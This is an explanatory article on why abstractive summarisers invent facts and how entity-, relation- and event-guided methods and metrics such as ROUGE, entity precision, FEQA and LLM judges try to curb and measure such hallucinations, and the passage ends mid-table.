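# Entity- and event-guided abstractive summarisation as a guard against invented facts

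## What is guided summarisation, and why do summarisers invent facts?

In guided summarisation, a program first picks out the people, places, numbers, relations or events that belong in a summary, then writes the summary from both that selection and the original text. The method attracts interest in large part because programs that summarise in their own words keep adding facts that the text does not contain.

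An invented news item shows the fault on a small scale.

> Fire swept through a furniture warehouse in Marlow Bay on Tuesday night, killing two security guards. Police arrested Dana Whitlock, a former manager, on Wednesday. The mayor said the building had failed a safety inspection in March.

A summariser working straight from this text, which is called the source, might produce:

> A Marlow Bay warehouse where two guards died in a fire had failed a safety inspection, Mayor Peter Harris has said.

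There is no Peter Harris in the item, and suppose that the mayor of Marlow Bay is really Ruth Adeyemi. A guided summariser would begin with a list, say "Marlow Bay, two, March", and write from that:

> A Marlow Bay warehouse where two guards died in a fire had failed a safety inspection in March, the mayor has said.

A summary is faithful if the source supports everything in it, and factual if everything in it is true in the world. A summary can be one without the other. "Mayor Ruth Adeyemi has said" would be factual but unfaithful, because the item doesn't give the mayor's name. If the reporter named the wrong suspect, a summary repeating that police arrested Dana Whitlock would be faithful but not factual.

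A hallucination is content that the source does not support. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) divides hallucinations into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination garbles material from the source. For example, "Dana Whitlock died in the fire" wrongly combines a name and a fire that both appear in the source. An extrinsic hallucination, such as Peter Harris, adds something the source does not contain. Paraphrases, and anything a reader can infer from the source, count as neither. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart. In an example from *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), a summary dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021, but the source gives 2019. The survey classes this error as intrinsic. The wrong year contradicts the source but also appears nowhere in it,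 so another annotator could reasonably call it extrinsic.

Guidance can take forms such as entities, relation triples and event records. Entities are named things such as Marlow Bay and Dana Whitlock, and many studies also count dates and numbers. A relation triple states a fact as a subject, relation and object, as in (police, arrested, Dana Whitlock). An event record holds more detail. For the arrest, it would have the trigger word "arrested", an event type, and arguments that fill roles, with police as the agent, Whitlock as the person detained and Wednesday as the time. A list of entities is compatible with "Dana Whitlock died in the fire", while a triple or an event record at least specifies what happened to her.

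### How a summariser writes

Summarisers come in two broad types. An extractive summariser copies passages, usually whole sentences, from the source. An abstractive one writes new sentences and may use words that the source lacks. *Get To The Point*, by See, Liu and Manning (2017), notes that copying large chunks of text ensures basic grammar and accuracy, but that paraphrase and generalisation require the abstractive approach. *FEQA* (2020) found that extractive systems were largely faithful to the source, while abstractive ones were more prone to factual error the further their sentences moved from its wording.

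An abstractive model reads the source and then produces the summary one word at a time (strictly one token, which may be a piece of a word). At each step it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, given the source *d* and the words *y* already written, and a likely word goes into the summary. The probability of a whole summary *s* is the product of the steps:

p(s|d) = p(y₁|d) × p(y₂|d, y₁) × p(y₃|d, y₁, y₂) × …

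The probabilities come from training. Developers usually start with a model such as BART or PEGASUS, which has already learned general patterns of English from a large body of text, and fine-tune it on pairs of sources and human-written reference summaries. The training procedure computes a loss for each word of the reference, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word, and adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. The loss is about 0.1 for a word given a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 for a word given 0.01.

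Fine-tuning on this loss teaches a model how long reference summaries are, how they begin and which details they favour. The loss does not depend on whether the source supports each word. Maynez and colleagues observe that this training does not necessarily reward faithfulness, and that a model can assign high probability to a summary that is inconsistent with its source. Many people now use large language models for summaries. These models work from instructions and need no reference summaries for the task, but they also learn by predicting the next word. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, list that objective among the causes of hallucinations in these models.

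### Learned patterns

Once the unguided summariser has written "Mayor", a name is most likely to come next, because news summaries so often have one there. The mayor's name isn't in the item, so the summariser produces a common English name that fits the pattern, Peter Harris.

Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, give an example of how little an article can matter to such a prediction. A simple language model trained on the Daily Mail would easily complete the headline "Can fish oils help fight prostate X?" with "cancer", whatever the article said.

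Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, tested how often a summariser could predict the next word without the article. They compared a BART summariser's next-word probabilities on BBC articles with those of two models given only the partial summary: the same summariser and the original BART before fine-tuning. For 17.6% of the words, both predictions made without the article were close to the one made with it. That figure overstates the danger, since nearly half of these words were prepositions and determiners. But the group also included "Khan" after "Sadiq", which was correct for a story about the London mayoral election but could easily have been wrong for one about a less famous Sadiq. The test shows that the summariser could have reached these words without the article, not that it ignored the article.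 About 70% of the words did depend on the article.

Sometimes the learned pattern replaces only part of a name. Maynez and colleagues print several machine summaries of an article about Zac Goldsmith, whom the Conservatives had chosen as their candidate for mayor of London. One has "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith", and another has "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin". The article mentions UKIP, then led by Nigel Farage, which is presumably where "Nigel" came from.

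Summarisers also invent facts based on associations with a person's name. Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, changed the first names and pronouns in real news articles so that the same story was about a man or a woman. From the female version of one article, a BART model produced a summary that called Melissa Levin the company's "first female executive", which the article did not support. The summary of the male version did not mention gender. Across their experiments, they found almost no sign that gender affected which people a summary included. The bias they did find was often in the hallucinations. *AdvSumm* (2025) documents a similar fault, in which BART added nationalities based on people's names.

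Early mistakes also tend to cause later ones. During training, the model always continues from the correct words of the reference, but in use it continues from the words it has already written. Ji and colleagues count this mismatch, known as exposure bias, among the causes of hallucination, especially in longer texts. A model that has written "Mayor Peter" is almost certain to add a surname, such as "Harris", and may well begin its next sentence with "Mr Harris".

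### What the reference summaries teach

The other main cause is the training data. Suppose a local journalist had written the reference summary for the warehouse story, and it read "Mayor Ruth Adeyemi has said". The loss would then push the model towards "Ruth" and "Adeyemi", although neither word is in the source. The model can learn from this pair that a name belongs after "Mayor", but not how to find that name.

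Whether a summariser invents facts often depends on how researchers built the dataset, and two datasets dominate the work on guided summarisation. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, created XSum from 226,711 BBC articles. Each article opens with a sentence that sums up the story, normally written by the same journalist. The researchers used that sentence as the reference summary and the rest of the article as the source. They wanted a task that copying could not solve, and even the article sentence closest to the reference overlaps poorly with it.

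CNN/DailyMail was first built as a reading test. Hermann and colleagues collected articles from the two news sites, along with the bullet points published beside them, and blanked out names in the bullet points. Later researchers joined the bullet points into multi-sentence reference summaries. Copying works very well on this dataset. See and colleagues found that taking an article's first three sentences scored slightly higher on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the reference, than their own abstractive system did.

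| | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Reference summary | The article's opening sentence, cut from the source | The news site's bullet points |
| Average length of reference | 23 words | 56 tokens |
| Words in the reference that are not in the source | 36% | 17% |
| Names in the reference that are also in the source | 79% | 96.5% |

The last row comes from *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Nan, Nallapati and colleagues, 2021), which matched names leniently, so that "Obama" in the source counted as a match for "Barack Obama" in the reference. Even so, about a fifth of the names in XSum's references have no match in the source. This happens because news stories often give a name or place only in the opening sentence, and removing that sentence removes the fact from the source. When Nan and colleagues discarded every XSum pair whose reference had an unmatched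 name, they lost about a third of the training set.

Names are not the only unsupported words in reference summaries. Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators read each of 500 XSum articles with its reference and mark every unsupported span of words. They counted a reference as hallucinated only if all three annotators had marked at least one word in common, and 76.9% of the references met that standard. This share is much higher than a fifth because a single unsupported word of any kind is enough, such as the year 2016 in the reference for the Goldsmith story, whose article never gives the date of the election.

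They also tested four summarisers trained on this data. Between 73% and 79% of the machine summaries contained a hallucination, about the same share as in the references. The journalists' extra facts were presumably true (Maynez and colleagues did not check them), but over 90% of the models' extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. The models had learned to add background as the journalists did, but without the journalists' knowledge to draw on.

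Bad references cannot fully explain hallucinations. Intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent the source, appeared in 7.4% of the references but in 17% to 20% of the machine summaries. Pretraining also mattered. Of two similar models fine-tuned on the same XSum pairs, the one pretrained on general language was faithful in 26.9% of cases, and the one that started from random weights in 20.7%. These systems date from 2020 and were tested on an unusually difficult dataset, so the rates do not carry over to current models.

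### Choosing the content first

Guided methods split the job in two. With *d* for the source, *c* for the chosen content and *s* for the summary:

p(c, s|d) = p(c|d) × p(s|c, d)

The first factor is the probability of choosing this content given the source. The second is the probability of writing this summary given the content and the source. The equation follows from the chain rule of probability and holds for any *c*, so it does not by itself guarantee faithfulness. Any benefit has to come from what the split makes possible.

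Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*, used one model for both extraction and writing. They listed each reference summary's entities, dates and numbers in order, and placed this entity chain in front of the summary. The model learned to produce the chain first, then the summary. A person or a program can stop the model after the chain, edit it, and let the model continue from the edited version. Other methods use a separate program for the extraction and feed its output to the model along with the source.

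A short list of entities is easy to check. A program can look up each entry in the source and delete Peter Harris before the summary is written. Removing him from finished prose is harder because the sentence around the name may need rewriting too. Narayan and colleagues also hoped that neighbouring words would have less influence on the entities in a chain. In the running text, "Mayor" comes immediately before the gap and makes a name likely to follow, but a list of entities need not include that word.

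But the model may not follow the list. Given "Marlow Bay, two, March", it can still write "Mayor Peter Harris". Narayan and colleagues acknowledge that their summary is not strictly bound to its chain; they hoped it would follow the chain because every training example did.

The list may also be wrong. A model that learns to make lists from XSum's references will learn to list names that are not in the source, for the same reason that an ordinary summariser learns to write them. Ji and colleagues warn that when planning is a separate step, hallucinations tend to grow from one step to the next. A summariser that follows its list closely will build a sentence around any false entry. Even an accurate list can leave room for error, since the names alone do not determine who did what. Nan and colleagues consider false relations between real entities much harder to identify than invented names.

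### Templates in the 1990s

The idea is older than neural summarisers. *Generating Summaries of Multiple News Articles* (McKeown and Radev, 1995) presented SUMMONS, a system that summarised news about terrorism from templates rather than from the articles themselves. The templates were forms with 25 fields, such as perpetrator, victim and type of event, which information-extraction programs had filled in from the news. These programs came out of the Message Understanding Conferences, a series of competitions backed by the American defence research agency DARPA.

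SUMMONS compared the templates, decided what to report, and turned the result into English with a hand-built lexicon and grammar. It had rules for combining reports, including a contradiction rule for sources that gave different facts about the same incident. The summary then attributed each version to its source. One sample summary of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing attributes a toll of at least six dead to Reuters and exactly five to the Associated Press. Part of the motive for SUMMONS was dissatisfaction with extraction, because sentences taken from different places read badly together and a pronoun could appear without the name it referred to.

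This kind of system cannot ignore its guidance, because it has nothing else to write from. SUMMONS could add descriptions of people and places from older news and reference works, but it had no learned associations from which to invent facts. However, it depended entirely on its templates. In *Generating Natural Language Summaries from Multiple On-Line Sources*, Radev and McKeown report that on a testbed of 200 templates it could produce fully worded summaries in only about half of the cases. In the rest, the templates were incomplete or held irrelevant information. They did no evaluation beyond that testbed, and covering any subject other than terrorism would have required new templates and new extraction rules.

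## How are invented facts counted, and what do the counts miss?

ROUGE, the most common score for summaries, compares a summary with a human-written reference, not with the source. ROUGE-1 divides the number of words the two share by the length of the summary to get precision, and by the length of the reference to get recall. Papers usually report the two combined as F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts have in the same order, with gaps allowed.

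Under this system an invented mayor costs almost nothing. Suppose the reference for the warehouse fire reads "A Marlow Bay warehouse where two guards died in a fire had failed a safety inspection, Mayor Ruth Adeyemi has said." The source does not name the mayor. Four possible summaries would score as follows:

| Summary | Does the source support it? | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| The same sentence, ending "Mayor Ruth Adeyemi has said" | No | 1.00 |
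| The same sentence, ending "the mayor has said" | Yes | 0.93 |
| The same sentence, ending "Mayor Peter Harris has said" | No | 0.90 |
| "Fire killed two security guards at a Marlow Bay warehouse that did not pass its March safety check, according to the mayor." | Yes | 0.42 |

Compared with the faithful version, using the name Peter Harris lowers the score by about 0.02, while an honest rewording lowers it by 0.5. The highest score goes to a name the summariser could not have found in the source.

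XL-Sum, like XSum, is a collection of BBC articles with some references that go beyond their source. Its creators found unsupported information in 37% of the English references they reviewed. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (Gilhuly and Shahzad, 2025) tested summarisers on XL-Sum and found that all of them were more consistent with the articles than the references were. On such data a summariser can raise its ROUGE score by becoming less faithful. *FEQA* compared ROUGE with people's ratings of the faithfulness of individual sentences. The correlation was about 0.15 on CNN/DailyMail, where 1 would be a perfect match, and was not significantly different from zero on XSum.

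### Counting names

Nan and colleagues proposed counting names instead. An off-the-shelf tagger marks the people, organisations, places, buildings, nationalities and named events in a summary, and a matching rule looks for each of them in the source. Write *h* for the generated summary, *s* for the source and *t* for the reference, or target. N(h) is the number of names in the summary, and N(h∩s) is how many of those have a match in the source. Then:

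precision-source = N(h∩s) / N(h)

This is the entity precision that later work on guided summarisation relies on, and a low value means that the summariser is inventing names. Three companion measures compare the summary's names with those in the reference:

precision-target = N(h∩t) / N(h)

recall-target = N(h∩t) / N(t)

F1-target = 2 × precision-target × recall-target / (precision-target + recall-target)

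A summary might read, "Police arrested Dana Whitlock after a fire at a Marlow Bay warehouse, which Mayor Peter Harris said had failed a safety inspection." The source contains two of its three names, Dana Whitlock and Marlow Bay, so precision-source is 2/3, or 0.67. The reference names Marlow Bay and Ruth Adeyemi. Only Marlow Bay is in both the summary and the reference, so precision-target is 1/3, recall-target is 1/2 and F1-target is 0.4. Dana Whitlock lowers precision-target as much as Peter Harris does, even though the source supports her, because the reference left her out. The three target measures assess whether the summariser chose the right names, and are poor measures of whether it made any up.

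The matching rule accepts a name if any part of it, other than a word like "the", appears anywhere in the source, whether or not it is capitalised. This means "Obama" matches "Barack Obama", but "Peter Whitlock" also passes because the surname is in the source. So does "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith", which a real summariser wrote about Zac Goldsmith. An invented "Mayor Baker" would pass in any story that mentions a baker. The rule can also reject a correct name, because "UK" has no match in a source that has only "Britain".

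The count excludes dates, times and numbers because they take too many forms for simple matching. A summary that dated the failed inspection to June instead of March, or gave the number of guards killed as twenty instead of two, would keep its score. A summary with no names leaves nothing to divide by, so a summariser that uses only general terms such as "a warehouse" and "an official" can never score badly.

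Nan and colleagues checked their tagger and matching rule by hand on ten XSum references and found no mistakes. XSum references average about two names each, so the check covered around 20 names. Even if one match in ten were wrong, a sample that small would show no mistakes about one time in eight. The bigger problem is that journalists wrote the ten summaries, and they do not produce blends like "Nigel Goldsmith", so the check covered none of the cases where the rule is weakest. Nan and colleagues also used the same rule to clean their training data and to score the results, so any kind of error the rule misses would stay in the training data and go uncounted in the scores.

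### True names in false sentences

A perfect matching rule would still miss a false sentence whose names are all real. Suppose the item had added that Sergeant Omar Reyes arrested Dana Whitlock, and a summariser wrote:

> Dana Whitlock arrested Omar Reyes after a fire in Marlow Bay.

All three names are in the source, so entity precision is 3/3 = 1. ROUGE is little help either. If the reference is "Omar Reyes arrested Dana Whitlock after a fire in Marlow Bay", the false version has exactly the same words, so its ROUGE-1 score is 1. Its ROUGE-L score drops to 8/11, or 0.73, but many faithful paraphrases would score lower.

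This is a relation error because the people and the arrest are real, but the summary connects them wrongly. The source contains the relation triple (Omar Reyes, arrested, Dana Whitlock), while the summary contains (Dana Whitlock, arrested, Omar Reyes). Comparing triples should expose the error, but in 2021 Nan and colleagues considered the extraction tools too inaccurate for practical use and left relations to future work. *FEQA* had tried the comparison a year earlier. The share of a summary's triples that were also extracted from the source had a correlation with human ratings of 0.09 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.02 on XSum.

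Summaries commonly misuse names or pronouns from the source, an error that Shen, Liang and Xuan (2023) studied in *Mitigating Intrinsic Named Entity-Related Hallucinations of Abstractive Text Summarization*. One article gave two death tolls for the war in Syria, 310,000 from the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights and at least 220,000 from the UN. The summary began "U.N.: More than 310,000 people have been killed". Another summary described a television presenter, who is a mother, discussing how to get "his" baby daughter to sleep, an error that involves no name.

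Shen and colleagues added two exercises to the training of a BART summariser. One rewards the model for associating each entity with the sentences about it rather than with other sentences, and the other does the same for the pronouns that refer to it. The training demands a wider margin between right and wrong pairings (hence "adaptive margin") where the model is bad at locating the entity in the text. They then read 100 summaries from each dataset and counted the errors:

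| | CNN/DailyMail, plain BART | CNN/DailyMail, with both exercises | XSum, plain BART | XSum, with both exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused entities (intrinsic) | 17 | 7 | 23 | 12 |
| Invented entities (extrinsic) | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong numbers | 1 | 5 | 13 | 12 |
| All errors | 36 | 31 | 80 | 55 |

On CNN/DailyMail, entity errors fell by 11 but the total fell by only 5, because wrong numbers, misspellings and a few other errors became more frequent. Counting only entity errors would have made the improvement look much larger.

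Plain BART also misused far more entities than it invented. If that holds generally, entity precision misses most of the entity errors in a summary. But the figure of one invented entity in 100 XSum summaries is hard to reconcile with the result from Nan and colleagues, whose BART model left about 6% of names unmatched on that dataset. At two names per summary, that would be around a dozen unmatched names per 100 summaries. The difference may be partly because Shen and colleagues counted wrong locations separately, and found ten of them.

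Summarisation models get numbers wrong in much the same way as names. In *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020) give an example of a summary in which a volcano has just killed at least 11 people. The article did mention "more than a dozen" deaths, but from an eruption in 2014. Zhao and colleagues point out that a reader may not notice a wrong quantity unless it is wildly off.

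Their verifier, HERMAN, checks dates, times, percentages, sums of money, measurements, ordinals and other numbers. To train it, they labelled XSum's reference summaries "verified", then made "unverified" copies by replacing a quantity with another of the same type from the same article. In use, a summariser produces several candidate summaries, and HERMAN selects the one whose quantities look best supported. It classified about 80% of test summaries correctly, but the test examples were made the same way as the training examples, and many of those labelled "verified" had quantities that the article may not support. About 55% of XSum's summaries contain a quantity, while fewer than 16% of those in the test set contain one that also appears in the article.

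In a small human test of HERMAN, three volunteers compared 37 pairs of summaries that differed mainly in one quantity. All three agreed on 19 pairs, choosing HERMAN's selection in 12 and the summariser's original in 7. If those 19 choices were coin tosses, HERMAN would win at least 12 about 18% of the time. At least two volunteers considered both summaries equally unfaithful in 21 of the 37 pairs.

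### Comparing events

*Event-based evaluation of abstractive news summarization* (You, Touileb and colleagues, 2025) uses event records to score Norwegian news summaries. An extraction program processes the article and the summary sentence by sentence and records each event, assigning it one of 34 types.

The comparison then has three levels. An event type in the summary counts as matched if the same type occurs in the article. A role counts if the article has that role in an event of that type. An argument counts if the type and role match and it scores above 0.7 against the article's argument on BERTScore, a measure of closeness in meaning. The comparison leaves out trigger words because summaries often reword them. The score for faithfulness to the article is the average of the three precisions, where precision is the share of the summary's items that match at each level.

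In "Dana Whitlock arrested Omar Reyes", the arrest matches, and so do its two roles, the person making the arrest and the person arrested. Neither argument matches, provided the similarity between the two names is below the threshold. The score is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67, compared with an entity precision of 1.

You and colleagues applied the measure to 33 articles, each with three human summaries and one from each of six language models. For every model, at least 93% of the event types in the summaries also occurred in the articles, so the models seldom made up a whole type of event. But the human summaries scored 90.7%, lower than any of the models. When You and colleagues replaced the program's list of events in the articles with one made by annotators, the human score fell to 74.2% and the models' scores to between 80% and 87%. The people who wrote the summaries presumably did not invent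 a quarter of their events, so much of the shortfall must come from the extraction and the annotation. The models' ranking also changed, and the one that came first with the program's events came fifth with the annotators' events.

The measure can also show which events a summary leaves out. The models covered between 44% and 85% of the event types in the human summaries, and You and colleagues conclude that language models and people disagree about which events are the main ones. Length explains some of the difference, since the two models with the best coverage also reported the most events. The study did not compare event scores with human judgements of faithfulness, so it is unclear how closely the two agree.

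### Entailment and question answering

An entailment classifier takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first implies the second. With the source as the first text and a summary sentence as the second, this comes close to the definition of faithfulness. But classifiers trained on the standard datasets of short sentence pairs were bad at judging faithfulness. *FEQA* found no significant correlation between one such classifier's scores and human ratings, probably because these models rely heavily on shared words. The classifier scored a sentence saying inspectors had rated a hospital ward "inadequate" at 73%, although the source sentence reported only that staff at the hospital were under "considerable pressure".

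Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, trained a classifier called FactCC to detect the kinds of mistakes summarisers make. For correct examples, they used sentences from news articles and paraphrases made by translating those sentences into another language and back. For incorrect examples, they swapped a name, number or pronoun for another, or negated the sentence. On 503 sentences from real summarisers, FactCC was 74% accurate on a scale where guessing gives 50%. The same underlying model scored only about 52% when trained on existing entailment or fact-checking data.

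Badly written summaries can also score well on these measures, because a sentence that breaks off before giving a name or number has less in it that could be wrong. Shen and colleagues compared their summariser with FactPEGASUS using SummaC, a later measure based on entailment. On CNN/DailyMail, FactPEGASUS averaged 85% and their system 72%. When they read the same summaries, they counted 44 unfinished sentences from FactPEGASUS and none from their own system.

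Question-answering checks test one detail at a time. *FEQA* hides a name or noun phrase in a summary sentence and generates a question whose answer is the hidden phrase. A second model answers the question from the source, and a different answer counts against the summary. One summariser wrote that the footballers Dean Marney and Steven Reid could return for a match. Asked who could return along with Reid, the answering model found Ross Wallace in the source instead of Dean Marney. The method should also catch the claim that Dana Whitlock arrested Omar Reyes, because the source has no answer to "Who arrested Omar Reyes?"

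*FEQA*'s scores correlated with human ratings at 0.32 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.26 on XSum. That was far better than any other measure in its comparison, but even a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the ratings. In a manual check of 100 questions, the answering model behaved correctly on 78. Some of the other problems came from how answers were compared, since "Donald Trump" loses marks when the other answer is "the President of the United States Donald Trump".

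Gilhuly and Shahzad avoid that problem by having a language model ask yes-or-no questions about the summary, with "unknown" as a third possible answer. If the answer to "Is Peter Harris the mayor?" is yes according to the summary but unknown according to the source, they count a hallucination. If the answer to "Did Dana Whitlock arrest Omar Reyes?" is yes according to the summary but no according to the source, they count an inconsistency. These two categories roughly match extrinsic and intrinsic errors. Because the language model can make mistakes, they also have it write an answer key with the questions and check whether its later answers from the summary match the key.

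### Human ratings

Researchers judge all these measures by how well they agree with people, but people do not agree well with each other. Kryściński and colleagues tried to collect labels from crowdworkers and gave up because agreement was too low. They cite earlier work that reached good agreement only with 12 annotations per example.

The instructions also matter. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, studied benchmarks in which each summary has a single human label, faithful or not. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, but they suspected that people accept a summary when most of it is right. They had five language models score every sentence, then compared the human label with the lowest sentence score (the strict rule) and with the average. On two of the four benchmarks, the human labels followed the average more closely with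 all five models. On the other two, they did so with three of the five.

They then looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models had flagged a sentence. These made up 2% to 40% of the summaries labelled faithful, depending on the benchmark. An annotator checked 78 of the flagged sentences against the source and found that 61 were unfaithful.

This leniency is a particular problem for research on guidance, because an invented mayor is often the only false detail in an otherwise sound summary. If raters overlook Peter Harris in the unguided summary, they will see no improvement when guidance removes him.

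It is sometimes unclear whether a detail counts as invented. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) describes ambiguity in the annotation as a key limitation of existing benchmarks. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of annotated summaries by ten language models, addresses this by adding two labels, "questionable" and "benign", between "consistent" and "hallucinated". "Benign" is for information that is missing from the article but supported by general knowledge, so it would apply to "Mayor Ruth Adeyemi".

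### Language models as judges

Many recent studies give the source and the summary to a large language model and ask it to look for unsupported content. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four sets of human-labelled summaries. The best combination of model and prompt, using GPT-4o, averaged 77% on a scale where guessing gives 50%. On *FaithBench*, which deliberately uses articles on which earlier detectors disagreed, the best result was 69%. Accuracy there rose to 84% when the judge, now o3-mini, was also given nine other summaries of the same article with human annotations. This method requires people to annotate summaries of every article in the test. Even this judge treated true but unsupported facts inconsistently, flagging 34 of the 84 "benign" summaries and passing the other 50.

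Newer models do better, although their agreement rates can overstate how well they detect hallucinations. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the human labels on two benchmarks 86% to 89% of the time. But only 18% of the summaries in SummEval, the larger benchmark, contain a hallucination, so a judge that passed every summary would be right 82% of the time. *DocScope* (2026) reports agreement of about 91% for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but it tested them on individual facts in answers about long documents rather than on summaries.

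When a model judge and a human label disagree, the label may be wrong. Atasoy and colleagues had two people review disputed cases. Where both models disagreed with the original label, the reviewers agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases on one benchmark and 55 of 63 on the other. The reviewers were two of the paper's authors and had read the models' explanations before deciding, which probably favoured the models. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) avoids this problem by using an expert auditor's labels for 522 case summaries. A GPT-4o judge came closer to those labels than the usual human annotators did on almost every measure.

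Smaller open models are less dependable judges. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, compared models' ratings with experts' ratings on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On consistency with the source, Gemma 3 reached 0.64 and Qwen 3.5 reached 0.53, both below the agreement among the experts. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict the experts' ratings from each model's internal activity. For Qwen 3.5, this raised agreement to 0.69, which suggests that the model's internal activity contained information about errors that was missing from its score. For Gemma 3, the classifier did worse than the model's own score.

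The measured hallucination rate can depend on which model judges the summaries. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the same 1,000 machine summaries for hallucinations. GPT-5.2 found none, while Claude flagged 25.5%. Five annotators then reviewed 100 cases on which the models disagreed, without knowing which model had given which verdict, and agreed with Claude in 84% of them.

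Comparisons between summarisers may be more reliable than the hallucination rates themselves, since a judge that is too lenient is lenient towards all of them. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) found that three different judges ranked the systems in much the same order. This suggests that the ranking depends little on which of them is used, but the three could still share a bias, such as favouring summaries that copy the source's wording.

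## Does listing the entities first keep invented ones out?

In the experiments that introduced the idea, listing the entities first did not keep invented ones out of the summary. Most of the improvement came from deleting unsupported entries from the list before the model wrote the summary, and from cleaner training data.

### Writing the list and the summary together

Narayan and colleagues gave the name FROST to their method, in which the model writes an entity chain before the summary. It changes the training data and leaves the design of the model alone. To build the chains, a tagger finds the named people, places and organisations in each reference summary, and search patterns find the dates and numbers. If the reference for the warehouse fire quotes Mayor Ruth Adeyemi, the training text becomes:

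> Entities: Marlow Bay, two, Ruth Adeyemi. Summary: A Marlow Bay warehouse where two guards died in a fire had failed a safety inspection, Mayor Ruth Adeyemi has said.

A single decoder, the part of the network that generates text, learns to produce both the entity chain and the summary from the source, and the loss covers the words in both.

Ruth Adeyemi is not in the source, and Narayan and colleagues acknowledge that a noisy reference like this one produces a noisy plan.

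FROST also adds entity chains to pretraining. It starts from PEGASUS, a summariser that learns from web pages and news articles through an exercise similar to summarising, in which a program removes the most important sentences from a document and the model writes them from what is left. FROST has the model list the entities in the missing sentences, of which there are up to five, before writing them. Among smaller models, ordinary pretraining followed by training with chains worked better than using chains from the start, so the final model was a finished PEGASUS trained for another million steps with chains. The exercise has the same flaw as XSum, since a removed sentence may contain the document's only mention of a name.

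When a summary has several sentences, the model can list every entity at the start, or list each sentence's entities just before writing that sentence. For a summary of the film *Frozen*, it could list "Frozen, Disney" before the first sentence and "Princess Anna, Kristoff, Snow Queen Elsa" before the second, or list all five before writing either. On CNN/DailyMail, listing everything at the start gave higher ROUGE scores and a closer match with the entities in the reference summary. Narayan and colleagues argue that names chosen halfway through a summary depend more on the words just before them.

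Nan and colleagues independently had the same idea. In their version, JAENS ("joint salient entity and summary generation"), a BART model writes a list of names, a separator and then the summary. They trained it only on reference summaries that had passed a check against the source.

They also tried teaching a model which entities are salient without having it write a list. For this method, summary-worthy entity classification, a program labels every token of the source. The label is B if the token begins an entity that the reference mentions, I if it continues one, and O otherwise. In the warehouse item, "Marlow" gets a B and "Bay" an I, while "Dana" and "Whitlock" both get an O because the reference leaves her out. The encoder, the part of the network that reads the source, has to predict these labels, and training minimises a combined loss:

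L = L(summary) + α × L(labels)

The weight α was 0.15 for XSum and 0.3 for CNN/DailyMail. The labels are not used after training, so any benefit must come from what the encoder has learned about identifying salient entities. Unlike a chain, the labels cannot train the model to predict the name Ruth Adeyemi, because the source contains no token for her that could be labelled.

### The effect of planning alone

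To measure faithfulness, Narayan and colleagues split XSum's test set in two. The easier part has about 3,500 items in which every name, date and number in the reference summary also occurs in the source. The harder part has about 7,800 items whose reference summaries each contain at least one name, date or number missing from the source.

On the easier items, a summariser has no need to go beyond the source, but PEGASUS without a plan still had an entity precision of only 0.800. Planning with chains lowered it to 0.770 when used only in fine-tuning and to 0.751 when also used in pretraining, so the share of unsupported entities rose from a fifth to a quarter. On the harder items, precision was 0.361 without a plan and 0.357 with the full method. Entailment classifier scores fell on both sets, and human ratings of faithfulness did not change significantly.

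The plans did improve the match with the reference. The F1 score for overlap with the reference's entities rose from 53.5 to 55.5 on XSum and from 49.9 to 53.2 on CNN/DailyMail. Training rewards this match, but XSum's references often contain names that their sources lack, so a model that gets better at imitating their choice of names may well invent more.

That cannot be the whole explanation. Narayan and colleagues also trained models only on pairs in which every entity in the reference occurs in the source, and planning still lowered entity precision on the easier items, from 0.887 to 0.806. Perhaps the planned summaries simply name more entities.

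### Cleaning the training data

Nan and colleagues had proposed this kind of filtering as a standalone remedy. Their program looks up each name in a reference summary and, if it finds no match in the source, discards the sentence containing the name. XSum's reference summaries have only one sentence, so a single unmatched name removes the whole training pair. The filter would drop the warehouse story from the training set because the name Ruth Adeyemi has no match in the source. On CNN/DailyMail, it mostly removes an occasional sentence, and it discards fewer than 400 of 287,000 pairs entirely.

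They trained BART on the original data and on the filtered data, then added the classification task or JAENS to the filtered version. On XSum, averaged over five training runs, the results were:

| | Names found in the source (precision-source) | Match with the reference's names (F1-target) | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 93.6% | 76.6% | 45.6 |
| Filtered data | 98.2% | 78.4% | 45.4 |
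| Filtered data and classification | 98.2% | 78.9% | 45.3 |
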